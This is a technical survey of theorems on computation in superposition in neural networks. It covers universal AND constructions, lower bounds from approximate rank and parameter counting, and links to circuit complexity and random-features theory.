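# Superposition capacity bounds, circuit complexity and the expressive power of neural networks

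## What is computation in superposition, and what do circuit complexity and expressivity theory measure?

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Researchers who study trained networks often find single neurons that respond to several unrelated properties of the input, and networks that seem to represent far more properties than they have neurons. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each property across many neurons and these representations overlap. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. In computation in superposition, a layer uses the overlapping representations to compute more new properties than it has neurons.

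Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how many elementary operations it takes to compute a function. Expressivity theory studies which functions a network of a given shape can compute with the best choice of weights. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems on how much a network of a given size can compute in superposition. The theorems use vocabulary from the study of trained networks, but many of their tools come from the older, related fields of circuit complexity and expressivity theory.

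### Features, directions and interference

The modern question starts with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that superposition emerged. They did not claim the idea was new, and related it to compressed sensing in mathematics and population codes in neuroscience.

Their networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU layer of width d has d neurons. It maps an input vector x to the activation vector ReLU(Wx + c), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector c holds one bias per neuron. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French". Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent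 with a dedicated neuron. The later theorems mostly avoid this question and treat a feature as a variable that is 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer stores m features with values x₁, …, xₘ as the sum h = x₁φ₁ + … + xₘφₘ, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector with d entries. The inner product of h with φᵢ gives a readout of feature i. If the directions have length 1, this readout equals xᵢ plus a contribution xⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ) from every other active feature j. These contributions, called interference, vanish if the directions are at right angles to each other, but d dimensions have room for only d such directions, so some interference is unavoidable when m > d. Its size depends on the sparsity k, the largest number of features active on any admissible input.

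Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example in which three features share two neurons. The feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart, so any two have an inner product of −0.5.

| Active features | Values of the two neurons | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
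| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two, the readings are half their proper size but still indicate the right pair. With all three active, the directions cancel and the two neurons hold the same values as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

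Training produces arrangements of this kind. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional middle layer on five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same model without the final ReLU never stores more features than its middle layer has dimensions.

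### When does a layer hold a feature?

The number of features a layer holds depends on what counts as holding one. Under the weaker standard in use, linear separability, a layer holds a feature if some weighted sum of its activations is higher, by any margin, on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, argue for a stronger standard, the ε-linear readout. An ε-linear readout of a feature f is a vector r such that r·a(x), plus a constant offset if needed, lies within ε of f(x) on every admissible input x, where a(x) is the activation vector. If ε is below 1/2, rounding the readout gives the feature's exact value.

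In the three-feature example, the best linear readout, with a suitable scale and offset, has a maximum error of 1/6 if at most one feature can be active at a time. The maximum error rises to 1/3 if two can be active at once, and to 1/2 if all three can, at which point the readout is useless. Separability holds in both of the first two cases, so it does not reflect the increase in error from 1/6 to 1/3.

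The choice of standard matters most for computed features. The AND of two stored features is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 when both are active and at most 1 otherwise, so if the feature directions do not interfere, the AND is already linearly separable in the stored vector. If linear separability were the standard, storing features would count as computing all their pairwise ANDs. Requiring an ε-linear readout with ε below 1/4 rules this out. Any linear readout of the stored vector is a weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant, so its values on (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as its values on (0,1) and (1,0). For AND these totals are 1 and 0, so the readout must be off by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four inputs, and reducing the error below that requires a nonlinear layer.

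Depth is another reason to require more than separability. Hänni and colleagues give an example of separable features whose AND no ReLU layer can make separable, so later layers can't always compute with features that are only separable. Features with small-ε readouts do support further computation.

### Storing features and computing new ones

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal unit vectors, but for any fixed tolerance μ, it holds exponentially many in d whose pairwise inner products are below μ in absolute value. The usual reference is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result on mapping point sets into fewer dimensions, but a short argument with random signs gives the same conclusion. If each entry of every vector is set to ±1/√d by a fair coin flip, the inner product of two vectors is an average of d random signs, and its absolute value is at least μ with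 probability at most 2e^(−μ²d/2). Since m vectors form fewer than m²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair fails is below 1 when m ≤ e^(μ²d/4), so a set of that size exists.

With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, this guarantees e²⁵ directions, about 72 billion. With d = 1,000 and the same μ, it guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 orthogonal directions already available. The guaranteed number exceeds d only when d is well above 1/μ².

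If at most k features are active, the interference on any reading is at most kμ. Directions with μ = ε/k therefore suffice for an ε-linear readout, and for fixed k and ε the required width grows only logarithmically in m. The limit on the number of active features cannot be dropped, because the three directions in the example cancel even though they are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

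So far we have discussed only storage, where every value in h is known before the layer stores it. Computing means producing new values. A single ReLU can compute the AND of two features, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ AND x₂ whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. At one neuron per pair, computing the ANDs of all pairs of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. A layer computes in superposition when it produces more new features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues found a first small example in networks trained to output the absolute values of sparse inputs. This task takes two ReLUs per feature if features don't share neurons, but the networks learned to share them. They conjectured that real networks are noisily simulating larger, sparser networks.

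The number of neurons that superposition can save in a computation depends heavily on the task. Hänni and colleagues study "universal AND", the fixed task of computing the AND of every pair of features, and show that polylogarithmically many neurons in m are enough when each feature has a separate input. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, allow any list of m′ pairwise ANDs to be specified and find that the width must then grow at least as fast as the square root of m′. They describe the difference between this width and the logarithmic width needed to store features as an exponential gap.

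### Circuits and their costs

A Boolean circuit computes with bits, using gates joined by wires without loops. Each gate applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT to the bits on its incoming wires, and one or more gates serve as outputs. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its input bits reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (Kane and Williams, 2015) traces the study of these gates to the 1940s, when they were used to model nerve cells. A threshold circuit of depth two, which has one row of gates feeding a single output gate, corresponds roughly to a neural network with one hidden layer. If a gate's weights and threshold t are whole numbers and its weighted sum is s, two ReLUs can replace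 it, because ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals its output. Replacing a ReLU with threshold gates takes more units, because a ReLU outputs a graded number and a gate outputs only one bit.

Counting a circuit's gates can give a quite different measure of its size from counting its wires. Take parity, the function that is 1 when the number of 1s among n bits is odd. Kane and Williams show that a depth-two threshold circuit that computes parity correctly on 99% of inputs needs about √n gates but about n^(3/2) wires, because each gate reads nearly all the bits. In a neural network, gates correspond to neurons and wires to non-zero weights, so this is the difference between counting neurons and counting parameters.

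The size of the weights is another resource. Some theorems allow any real weights, while others allow only integers whose magnitude is at most polynomial in n, the number of input bits. Even with real weights, threshold gates on n bits can compute at most 2^(O(n²)) different functions, so O(n²) bits are enough to specify which function a gate computes, however precise its weights are.

### What an expressivity theorem leaves out

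An expressivity theorem identifies functions that a network of a given shape can compute with some choice of weights. For example, depth-two threshold circuits with 2^(O(n)) gates can compute every Boolean function of n bits, a classic result that Kane and Williams credit to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The construction uses one gate for each input string on which the function equals 1. Each of these gates fires only on its own string, and the output gate fires if any of them does.

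Such a theorem doesn't establish whether training ever reaches the weights in question. Shi and colleagues point out that the same is true of the superposition constructions, and they describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which the result depended on the loss function. A network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. When trained to minimise squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and handled all of them, though with somewhat weakened outputs. Good shared weights existed in both cases, but training found them only with the second loss. Lower bounds don't have this limitation, because if no setting of the weights computes a function, no training method will find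 one.

### One function or a whole family

A lower bound on circuit size can apply to most functions or to a specific function, and the second kind is far harder to prove. There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits, so most functions have no small circuit. Claude Shannon used this argument in 1949 to show that most functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates, but it doesn't identify any of those functions.

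The known lower bounds for explicit functions are far smaller. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best as about 5n gates for circuits of AND, OR and NOT, and 3.1n if every two-input gate is allowed. Mishra and Santhanam have since raised the second figure to 3.5n, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). The main technique, gate elimination, may not improve these bounds much further, since *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) cites a proof that one formal version of it cannot give a bound above 5n.

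A single neural network architecture can serve many tasks, with its parameters selecting among them. Adler and Shavit model this as a procedure T that takes a parameter string p and an input u, and that must be able to compute every function in some family when given the right p. If the family has N members, some member needs at least log₂ N bits of parameters, because different functions need different strings. For example, four features form six pairs, whose ANDs can be output in 720 different orders. A network that must be able to produce any of these orders needs at least 10 bits of parameters. If the order is fixed, there is only one function to compute, and this argument gives a lower bound of zero. A fixed task can therefore have a very small network even if the family that contains it has a large lower bound.

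The distinction between a single function and a family of functions is not always clean, because one function can encode a whole family. Andreev's function, which Kane and Williams use, takes the complete table of values of another function as part of its input and looks up one entry. The input therefore holds the description that a neural network would store in its parameters. If the table is fixed to that of a hard function, the circuit has to compute that hard function. Kane and Williams use this to turn a counting argument into a lower bound for one explicit function, of order n^(3/2)/log³ n gates at depth two.

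Recent superposition theorems draw on older mathematics. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) determines, to leading order, how wide a randomly coded vector must be for one layer of threshold units to read off all pairwise ANDs. It takes a central identity from the theory of communication codes and much of the rest from the statistics of extreme values. The sparsity assumption also greatly reduces the number of inputs to consider. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings of 1,000 features, only 500,501 have at most two features active, and a function that has to be right on so few inputs may be easy to compute for reasons unrelated to superposition. Do the superposition theorems establish anything that doesn't follow from the older theory or the sparsity assumption?

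## How can a few neurons carry the AND of every pair of features?

Universal AND is a good first test case because superposition saves so many neurons on it. The obvious design uses one neuron for each of the roughly m²/2 pairs of features, while the layer built by Hänni and colleagues has width only polylogarithmic in m. Two older ideas, the approximate rank of a matrix and random features, explain most of this saving.

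### Random subsets and averaging

The m features form N = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. In the construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, and each feature enters each subset independently with probability p = log² m/√d. Every feature a neuron reads has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron with c active features in its subset therefore outputs ReLU(c − 1), which is 0 unless at least two are active. For example, a neuron that reads features 2, 5 and 9 outputs 1 when only 2 and 5 are active, and also when only 5 and 9 are active, so its output alone does not reveal the pair.

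The readout for a pair of features averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features can make this average inaccurate. In the table, r is the number of other active features in a neuron's subset, and the last column gives the expected error over the random choice of subsets.

| Active features in the pair | Output of each neuron in the average | Correct value | Expected error |
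|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 + r | 1 | at most (k − 2)p |
| one | r | 0 | at most (k − 1)p |
| neither | r − 1, or 0 if r = 0 | 0 | at most k²p²/2 |

The readout is never below the correct value, and it exceeds that value only when other active features share the pair's neurons. Each of these features appears in about a fraction p of those neurons, so the typical error is about kp, or k log² m/√d. For the guarantee to hold for every pair and every admissible input at once, each average must also include enough neurons to keep random variation small. About dp² = log⁴ m neurons read any given pair, which is more than enough. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough for any fixed k.

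This bound is small compared with the number of pairs only when m is very large. At m = 10⁶, as Shi and colleagues point out, log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, which is a twentieth of the roughly 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/ε², which at ε = 0.2 raises it to 6.2 × 10¹¹ neurons, more than one per pair. If the hidden constant is 1, the construction at this ε uses fewer neurons than there are pairs only above about 1.2 million features.

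The eighth power comes from the proof, which ignores logarithmic factors, and the design can work with a much smaller layer. Suppose that at most two features are active, keep ε = 0.2, and fix p at 0.1. In a layer of 150,000 neurons, about 1,500 read any given pair, and about 150 of those also read any given third feature. The error can exceed 0.2 only if more than a fifth of some pair's neurons also read the same third feature. There are 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose a pair and a third feature, but standard tail bounds put the chance that any of these combinations exceeds that fraction below 6%. A suitable layer of 150,000 neurons therefore exists, with one neuron for every 3 million pairs. For general k and ε, a constant p of about ε/(2k) gives a width of order k³ log m/ε³.

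The design extends to ANDs of n features. With a bias of −(n − 1), a neuron responds only when at least n of its features are active, and averaging the neurons that read all n features in a given AND computes that AND. Any Boolean function of a few features is a weighted sum of such ANDs, so one layer can make all of these functions readable. But only about dpⁿ neurons contribute to each average, and p must stay near ε/k, so the width d must grow with n at least as fast as (k/ε)ⁿ.

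### The readouts that the width leaves out

This construction doesn't reduce the number of gates a circuit needs for universal AND. Such a circuit has to output N different functions, none of which is simply an input bit, so it needs at least N gates. The obvious circuit, with one AND gate per pair, has exactly N. To turn the superposed layer into a circuit with the same outputs, we have to add a threshold gate for each pair to check whether that pair's average exceeds 1/2. If each ReLU counts as one gate, the total is N + d, slightly more than in the obvious circuit.

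Superposition does even worse on wire count. An AND gate has two incoming wires, while each output gate here takes input from about 1,500 neurons in the 150,000-neuron example, and about 158,000 with the value of p in the published proof. The depth also rises from one to two. Computing universal AND in superposition therefore takes more resources by every standard measure of circuit complexity.

The construction does reduce the number of units between the inputs and the readouts, which is the dimension of the vector that carries the answers. Research on superposition usually counts only these units. Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND in *Compressed Computation* and notes that the readout layer makes such a model effectively two layers deep, with no limit on its parameters. Li and colleagues likewise give every conjunction its own readout unit and count only the width of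 the stored vector.

Counting this way makes sense if the rest of the network uses only a few of the ANDs, or uses them only in combination. If a later neuron uses the sum of T different ANDs, its weight vector can be the sum of their T readout vectors, so none of the ANDs needs its own neuron. The errors also add, so the result may be off by as much as Tε. A narrow layer can therefore make every pairwise AND available to the next layer, provided that the number of ANDs each later neuron uses is small compared with 1/ε.

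### A lower bound from approximate rank

The matrix M has a row for each pair of features and a column for each admissible input, and each entry is the AND of the row's pair on the column's input. A layer of width d turns each input into d numbers, and every readout is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The readouts therefore form a matrix of the same shape as M whose rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d + 1. If the readouts are ε-linear, this matrix agrees with M to within ε in every entry, so d + 1 is at least the smallest rank of any matrix that close to M, which mathematicians call the approximate rank of M.

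*The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications* (Alon, Lee and colleagues, 2013) defines the ε-rank of a matrix as the smallest rank of any matrix that matches it to within ε in every entry. So the width of the layer is at least the ε-rank of M, minus one. Researchers had already studied ε-rank in communication complexity, game theory, learning theory and other fields.

The columns of M for inputs with exactly two active features form the N × N identity matrix, because each of these inputs makes exactly one AND true. This matrix has exact rank N. A layer with error-free linear readouts would therefore need at least N − 1 neurons, essentially as many as the obvious design, so any substantial saving requires tolerating some error.

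Allowing a small error greatly reduces the rank needed. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) cites a 1974 bound showing that a matrix of rank n can approximate the N × N identity with an error of at most 2√(ln N/n). With N = 5 × 10¹¹, the number of pairs among a million features, a rank of about 2,700 is enough for an error of 0.2. If the error is at most 1/3, the rank must still grow at least logarithmically with N, because the N columns of the approximating matrix must stay well apart from one another, and the number of such columns that fit in an n-dimensional space is at most exponential in n.

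A stronger bound also shows how the rank depends on ε. In *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, Noga Alon describes a lower bound on the rank of matrices whose diagonal entries are much larger than the rest. The course handout *Paper 4 Quiz* (2008) states the relevant version, from 2003, for symmetric N × N matrices with 1s on the diagonal and all other entries at most ε in absolute value. If ε is between 1/√N and 1/2, the rank is at least of order log N/(ε² log(1/ε)).

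The matrix of readouts does not quite have this form, since its diagonal entries are only within ε of 1 and it need not be symmetric. To repair it:

1. Divide each row by its diagonal entry. This leaves the rank unchanged and raises the limit on the other entries from ε to ε/(1 − ε).
2. Average the matrix with its transpose, which makes it symmetric and at most doubles the rank.

For ε up to 1/3, the new limit is at most 1/2, so the theorem applies. Since N is about m²/2, log N is about 2 log m. Therefore, for ε between about 2/m and 1/3, any layer that makes all pairwise ANDs readable to within ε must have a width at least on the order of log m/(ε² log(1/ε)).

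This argument holds however the activations are computed, whether with any nonlinearity and any number of earlier layers or even with a lookup table. It gives a lower bound on storage, because linear readouts of the last vector have to distinguish N possible answers. Hänni and colleagues write their condition for storing m features in the same form, with readouts that approximate the m × m identity. For the same ε, moving from storing m features to computing all their pairwise ANDs doubles log N, and so only doubles this lower bound.

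### Squaring a code

The blog post *a wonderful riff on rank* (2012) gives an upper bound of order log N/ε² for the ε-rank of the N × N identity, only a factor of log(1/ε) above Alon's lower bound. This bound alone does not give a neural layer, which must also compute its activations from the features and have correct readouts even when more than two features are active. Squaring meets both requirements without ReLU.

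Give each feature i a vector sᵢ of d random signs, each +1 or −1, and store an input as the sum h of the vectors of its active features. Then square every entry of h. Write sᵢ∘sⱼ for the entry-by-entry product of two sign vectors. Since the square of a sign is 1, the squared vector is

h∘h = (number of active features) × (1, 1, …, 1) + 2 × (sum of sᵢ∘sⱼ over all active pairs).

So squaring a code for the features produces a code for their pairs, in which the pair i, j has the direction sᵢ∘sⱼ. The inner product of h∘h with sᵢ∘sⱼ, divided by 2d, approximates the AND of i and j. If the pair is active, its term contributes exactly 1. Every other term contributes an average of d random signs, multiplied by a small factor. If all these averages are at most μ in absolute value, the total error is at most k²μ/2. The counting argument that gave exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions applies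 again, with sets of two and four features in place of pairs of vectors, and gives a width of order k⁴ log m/ε². About 10,600 squaring neurons are enough for the earlier example, which has a million features, at most two of them active, and an error of 0.2.

ReLUs can imitate the squares exactly. Each entry of h is a whole number between −k and k, and 2k ReLUs can reproduce the square function at those points. For k = 2, the formula is

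h² = ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) + 2 ReLU(h − 1) + 2 ReLU(−h − 1).

A ReLU layer of about 42,000 neurons is therefore enough for the same example. For any fixed k, the minimum width for universal AND is between log m/(ε² log(1/ε)) and log m/ε², up to constant factors.

Hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols as high-dimensional random vectors, has long bound two symbols into a pair by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. Hänni and colleagues list this field as related work.

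In the middle of a network, the inputs themselves would arrive in superposition. To handle this, the random-subset construction of Hänni and colleagues first recovers each feature by a linear readout along its direction, then feeds these readings to the neurons. Each neuron reads about mp features, and each reading carries interference of about 1/√d from every active feature. If the signs are random, the total interference is about √(kmp/d), which is small only while mp is well below d. With p = log² m/√d, this requires a width of roughly m^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the same exponent, but its formal theorem for superposed inputs has √m.

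The task requires neither figure. In the squaring construction, the layer's width is still logarithmic in m even though the layer receives only the vector h, which holds all m features in superposition. A corollary in the same paper similarly shows that for any m polynomial in d, some encoding of the features allows a layer of d ReLUs to make all pairwise ANDs readable with an error of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The polynomial width therefore comes from using random subsets on superposed inputs.

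| Construction or bound | Form of the inputs | Width for fixed k |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, published proof | separate | log⁸ m/ε² |
| Random subsets, constant p | separate | log m/ε³ |
| Random subsets, published theorem | superposed | √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors |
| Squared random signs, built from ReLUs | separate or superposed | log m/ε² |
| Lower bound from approximate rank | separate or superposed | log m/(ε² log(1/ε)) |

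### Random layers and random features

A ReLU layer can make the ANDs readable even with random weights, whereas the squaring construction needs carefully placed ReLUs. Hänni and colleagues prove this for normally distributed weights and no biases, once the layer's width exceeds 1/ε² by a factor of some power of log m. The readout for a pair adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights for the pair have the same sign, subtracts the other outputs, and rescales the result. They took the idea for the proof from squared activations, and the readout follows the same pattern of signs as sᵢ∘sⱼ.

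A short calculation shows why this works for so many activation functions. Suppose all weights are +1 or −1, let σ be the activation function, and let z be the total contribution of the other active features to a neuron. If feature i is inactive, the sign of its weight has no bearing on the neuron's output, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average. If both features of the pair are active, the expected contribution per neuron is the average over z of

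¼[σ(z + 2) − 2σ(z) + σ(z − 2)].

This quantity measures how much σ curves. It is zero for a linear function and positive for both the square and the ReLU, so a wide enough random layer can separate the signal from the noise with either activation.

Unlike the square, the ReLU gives a result that depends on how many other features are active. The squared expression equals 2 whatever z is, but the ReLU expression averages 1/2 when the pair is active alone and 1/4 when a third feature is also active. A readout scaled to give 1 in the first case therefore gives 1/2 in the second. To avoid this, Hänni and colleagues assume in their detailed proof that all input vectors have nearly the same length, which for nearly orthogonal directions means nearly the same number of active features. Where this assumption fails, they first add two layers that equalise the lengths.

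Trained networks seem to develop dense wiring of this kind rather than sparse subsets. In the main experiments by Newgas, a layer of 1,000 ReLUs learned the 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, with exactly three features active on each input. The weights into each neuron clustered around two values. In a representative case, three quarters were about 0.1 and the rest about −0.25, so every neuron was connected to every feature. The learned readouts had the same sign pattern as in the random-layer theorem. Training did not dedicate a neuron to each pair even when the layer had enough neurons to do so.

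Newgas also froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout, and found a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor over the random layer. The paper's approximate analysis gives a readout error variance of order k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d log² m) for random subsets with the published p. By this estimate, the dense circuit has less noise when k is small compared with √d/log² m. In the experiments, solutions of this kind began to break down once about 10 of the 100 features were active, particularly in narrow layers. Some networks then learned a purely additive readout, roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two features.

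In two 2008 papers, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht analysed random features, a method of drawing a hidden layer at random and choosing only the output weights. The basic argument for this method also applies to universal AND. Each readout is an average of d independent terms, so for a given pair and input, the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially in ε²d. With at most k active features, there are fewer than m^(k+2) combinations of pair and input. A width of order log m/ε², times a factor that depends only on k, therefore makes the chance of any such error small.

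Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results on random layers resemble those of Rahimi and Recht, but note that the earlier results assume fewer true features than dimensions, while superposition requires more. This difference matters for the application but hardly affects the proof. The number of features, m, enters the counting argument only through the logarithm of the number of combinations, so the argument is the same when m exceeds the dimension d. The proof depends much more on k, the limit on the number of active features. Without that limit, there would be 2^m inputs to cover, and the same argument would need a width proportional to m.

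The small width of universal AND therefore follows from known methods once the task is posed. The superposition paper posed it and also required each layer to take features in superposition and return their ANDs in superposition, so that one layer's output can serve as another's input. The older results had no reason to require this. Hänni and colleagues emulate deep circuits by combining these layers with others that remove accumulated error. Neither approximate rank nor a single layer of random features addresses how to chain layers.

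The result also affects how researchers interpret probes of trained networks. A probe is a linear readout fitted to a network's activations to test whether the network represents some property. Sam Marks observed in 2024 that probes on language models could find the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is active. Hänni and colleagues suggest that universal AND could explain this, because the exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂) and so is readable wherever the features and their AND are. Since random weights already make every AND readable, a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the property. Newgas adds that in the trained toy circuit the exclusive-or needs much larger readout weights than the features themselves, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will usually detect the plain feature instead.

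## Why does computing freely chosen ANDs take about the square root as many neurons?

In universal AND, the list of outputs is always the same for a given number of features. A layer inside a larger network usually has a more specific job, such as detecting "in French" together with "legal text" and passing the result to a particular place. In a paper released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Adler and Shavit study the task in which a user can choose any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs of m features. For this chosen-AND task, which they call 2-AND, a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least order √(m′ log m′), and a width of order √m′ · log m′ is enough.

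### Counting the possible lists

The lower bound uses the model described earlier, in which a fixed procedure T receives a parameter string and an input. Adler and Shavit call T a parameter-driven algorithm for a family of functions if every function F in the family has a string P(F) such that T(P(F), u) = F(u) for every admissible input u. The definition allows any T, even an uncomputable one, so a lower bound on the length of P(F) holds for any activation function and any wiring.

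The lower bound for the chosen-AND task follows from a short count:

1. Fix any m′ different pairs of features, and consider all m′! orders in which a network could output their ANDs.
2. These orders give m′! different functions. If one of the chosen pairs is active and every other feature is inactive, exactly one output is 1, and its position is that pair's place in the order. One such input per pair therefore reveals the whole order.
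3. Since different functions need different parameter strings, strings of B bits are enough only if 2^B ≥ m′!, which means B ≥ log₂(m′!).

By Stirling's formula, log₂(m′!) is about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44), so the number of bits grows as m′ log m′. If strings can differ in length, some functions can have short ones, but fewer than one function in 2^c can have a string more than c bits shorter than log₂(m′!). Adler and Shavit state their theorem for almost all functions and leave out the c bits, which don't affect the rate of growth.

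The family is larger if the pairs can vary as well as their order. For a million ANDs of 10,000 features, specifying the order alone requires 18.5 million bits, and specifying both the pairs and their order requires 25.6 million. A plain list of the pairs takes almost exactly the same space. The 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, so naming one pair takes 25.6 bits and naming a million takes 25.6 million.

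A network with one neuron per AND is essentially such a list, since its wiring specifies which two inputs feed each neuron. Superposition therefore cannot save many bits, and the lower bound is the same with or without it. Superposition can only spread those bits over fewer neurons.

### Networks that make mistakes

Real networks make errors, and tolerating errors could in principle make the bound much smaller. If two functions differ on a single input, a network that is allowed to be wrong on that input needs no bits to tell them apart. Errors from random choices inside the network do not cause this problem if the right answer is more likely than not, because repeated runs reveal it. The problem remains when a network is always wrong on some inputs.

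Let U be a set of m′ inputs, one for each chosen pair, with only that pair active. Suppose the network may be wrong on up to a fraction δ < 1/2 of U. Adler and Shavit select a subfamily of orders, any two of which differ on more than 2δm′ of these inputs. A network built for one of these orders differs from it on at most δm′ inputs, so it differs from every other order in the subfamily on more than δm′. The closest order in the subfamily is therefore the one the network was built for, and no two of these orders can share a parameter string.

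Coding theorists call a set of orders this far apart a permutation code. A greedy procedure builds a large one by picking any order, discarding all orders that differ from it in at most 2δm′ places, and repeating with those that remain. Each pick discards at most m′!/((1 − 2δ)m′)! orders, so the code ends up with at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! orders. The logarithm of this number still grows as m′ log m′ for any fixed δ below 1/2.

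For a million ANDs, an error rate of 10% lowers this bound from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million. A more direct count gives a slightly better bound of 16.5 million bits. Each parameter string determines the network's outputs on all of U, and at most m′!/((1 − δ)m′)! orders match those outputs on all but δm′ inputs. Covering all m′! orders therefore takes at least ((1 − δ)m′)! different strings. This count works for any δ below 1.

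Both arguments depend on the choice of U. If every pair of the 10,000 features were equally likely to be active, a million listed pairs would make up only 2% of the possible inputs. A network that always output zeros would then be right 98% of the time and need no parameters. Shi and colleagues include this among their cautions about the theorem. The bound applies to networks that detect a fair share of the listed pairs when they occur, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error over all inputs.

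### How much of the bound comes from the order?

The m features form N = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the number of functions is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs out of N. For a million ANDs of 10,000 features, this leaves 7.1 million of the 25.6 million bits. As the list approaches the complete set of pairs, the number of bits falls to zero, because there is only one complete set.

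Adler and Shavit prove that this unordered task needs at least m′ log₂(N/m′) bits. This bound is of order m′ log m when m′ is polynomially smaller than N, and of order m′ when m′ is smaller by a constant factor. If the network may also err on a fraction of inputs below 1/8, they prove a lower bound of order m′ for lists of up to half of all pairs. The proof uses an error-correcting code to choose, from 2m′ candidate pairs, exponentially many sets of m′ pairs, any two of which differ in at least m′/2 places.

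If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, a correct network only has to output how many of the listed ANDs are true. When exactly two features are active, this number is 1 if their pair is on the list and 0 if it isn't. A network with a single output neuron that computes this number is therefore subject to the same bound. The bound comes from the number of bits needed to store the list, which doesn't depend on how many outputs the network has.

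### From bits to neurons

To turn bits into neurons, Adler and Shavit assume that every layer has d neurons and takes its input from d neurons, so that its weights form a d × d matrix. With L layers and b bits per weight, and ignoring the much smaller number of biases, the network can compute every order only if

L · d² · b ≥ log₂(m′!).

For m′ = 10⁶, the right-hand side is about 18.5 million, so a single layer with 4 bits per weight needs at least about 2,150 neurons. The square root in the theorem arises here because d neurons have d² connections to the previous layer, and those connections store the list.

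| Layers | Bits per weight | Minimum width for a million ANDs in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 4 | 2,150 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,075 |
| 10 | 4 | 680 |
| 100 | 16 | 108 |

The bound on d is of order √(m′ log m′) only if the depth and the precision stay constant as m′ grows. If either can increase, the inequality allows a narrower network.

The assumption of square matrices has an even larger effect. If the features are instead input on m separate neurons and each of the m′ ANDs has its own output neuron, the matrices on either side of a hidden layer of width d have d(m + m′) weights in total. With 10,000 features, a million ANDs and 4 bits per weight, the inequality then requires only 5 hidden neurons.

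The same inequality limits how many ANDs a layer can compute. A layer of 10,000 neurons with 4 bits per weight can produce at most about 17.7 million ANDs in any requested order, whereas a vector of the same width can hold at least 72 billion feature directions with inner products below 0.1. In general, a layer of d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d freely chosen ANDs, while the number of stored features can be exponential in d.

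Most of this exponential gap comes from the freedom to choose which result goes where, rather than from computing new features. Adler and Shavit prove the same lower bound for a task called Neural Permutation, in which the network receives m features and has to return them in any requested order. The network still needs log₂(m!) bits, even though none of its outputs is a new feature. In universal AND, all the outputs are new, but the lower bound on width is only about twice the one for storage.

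### Output channels

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the bound. It computes any list of m′ ANDs exactly, using a constant number of layers of width O(√m′ log m′), as long as at most two features are active. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so the outputs of one such network can serve as the inputs to another.
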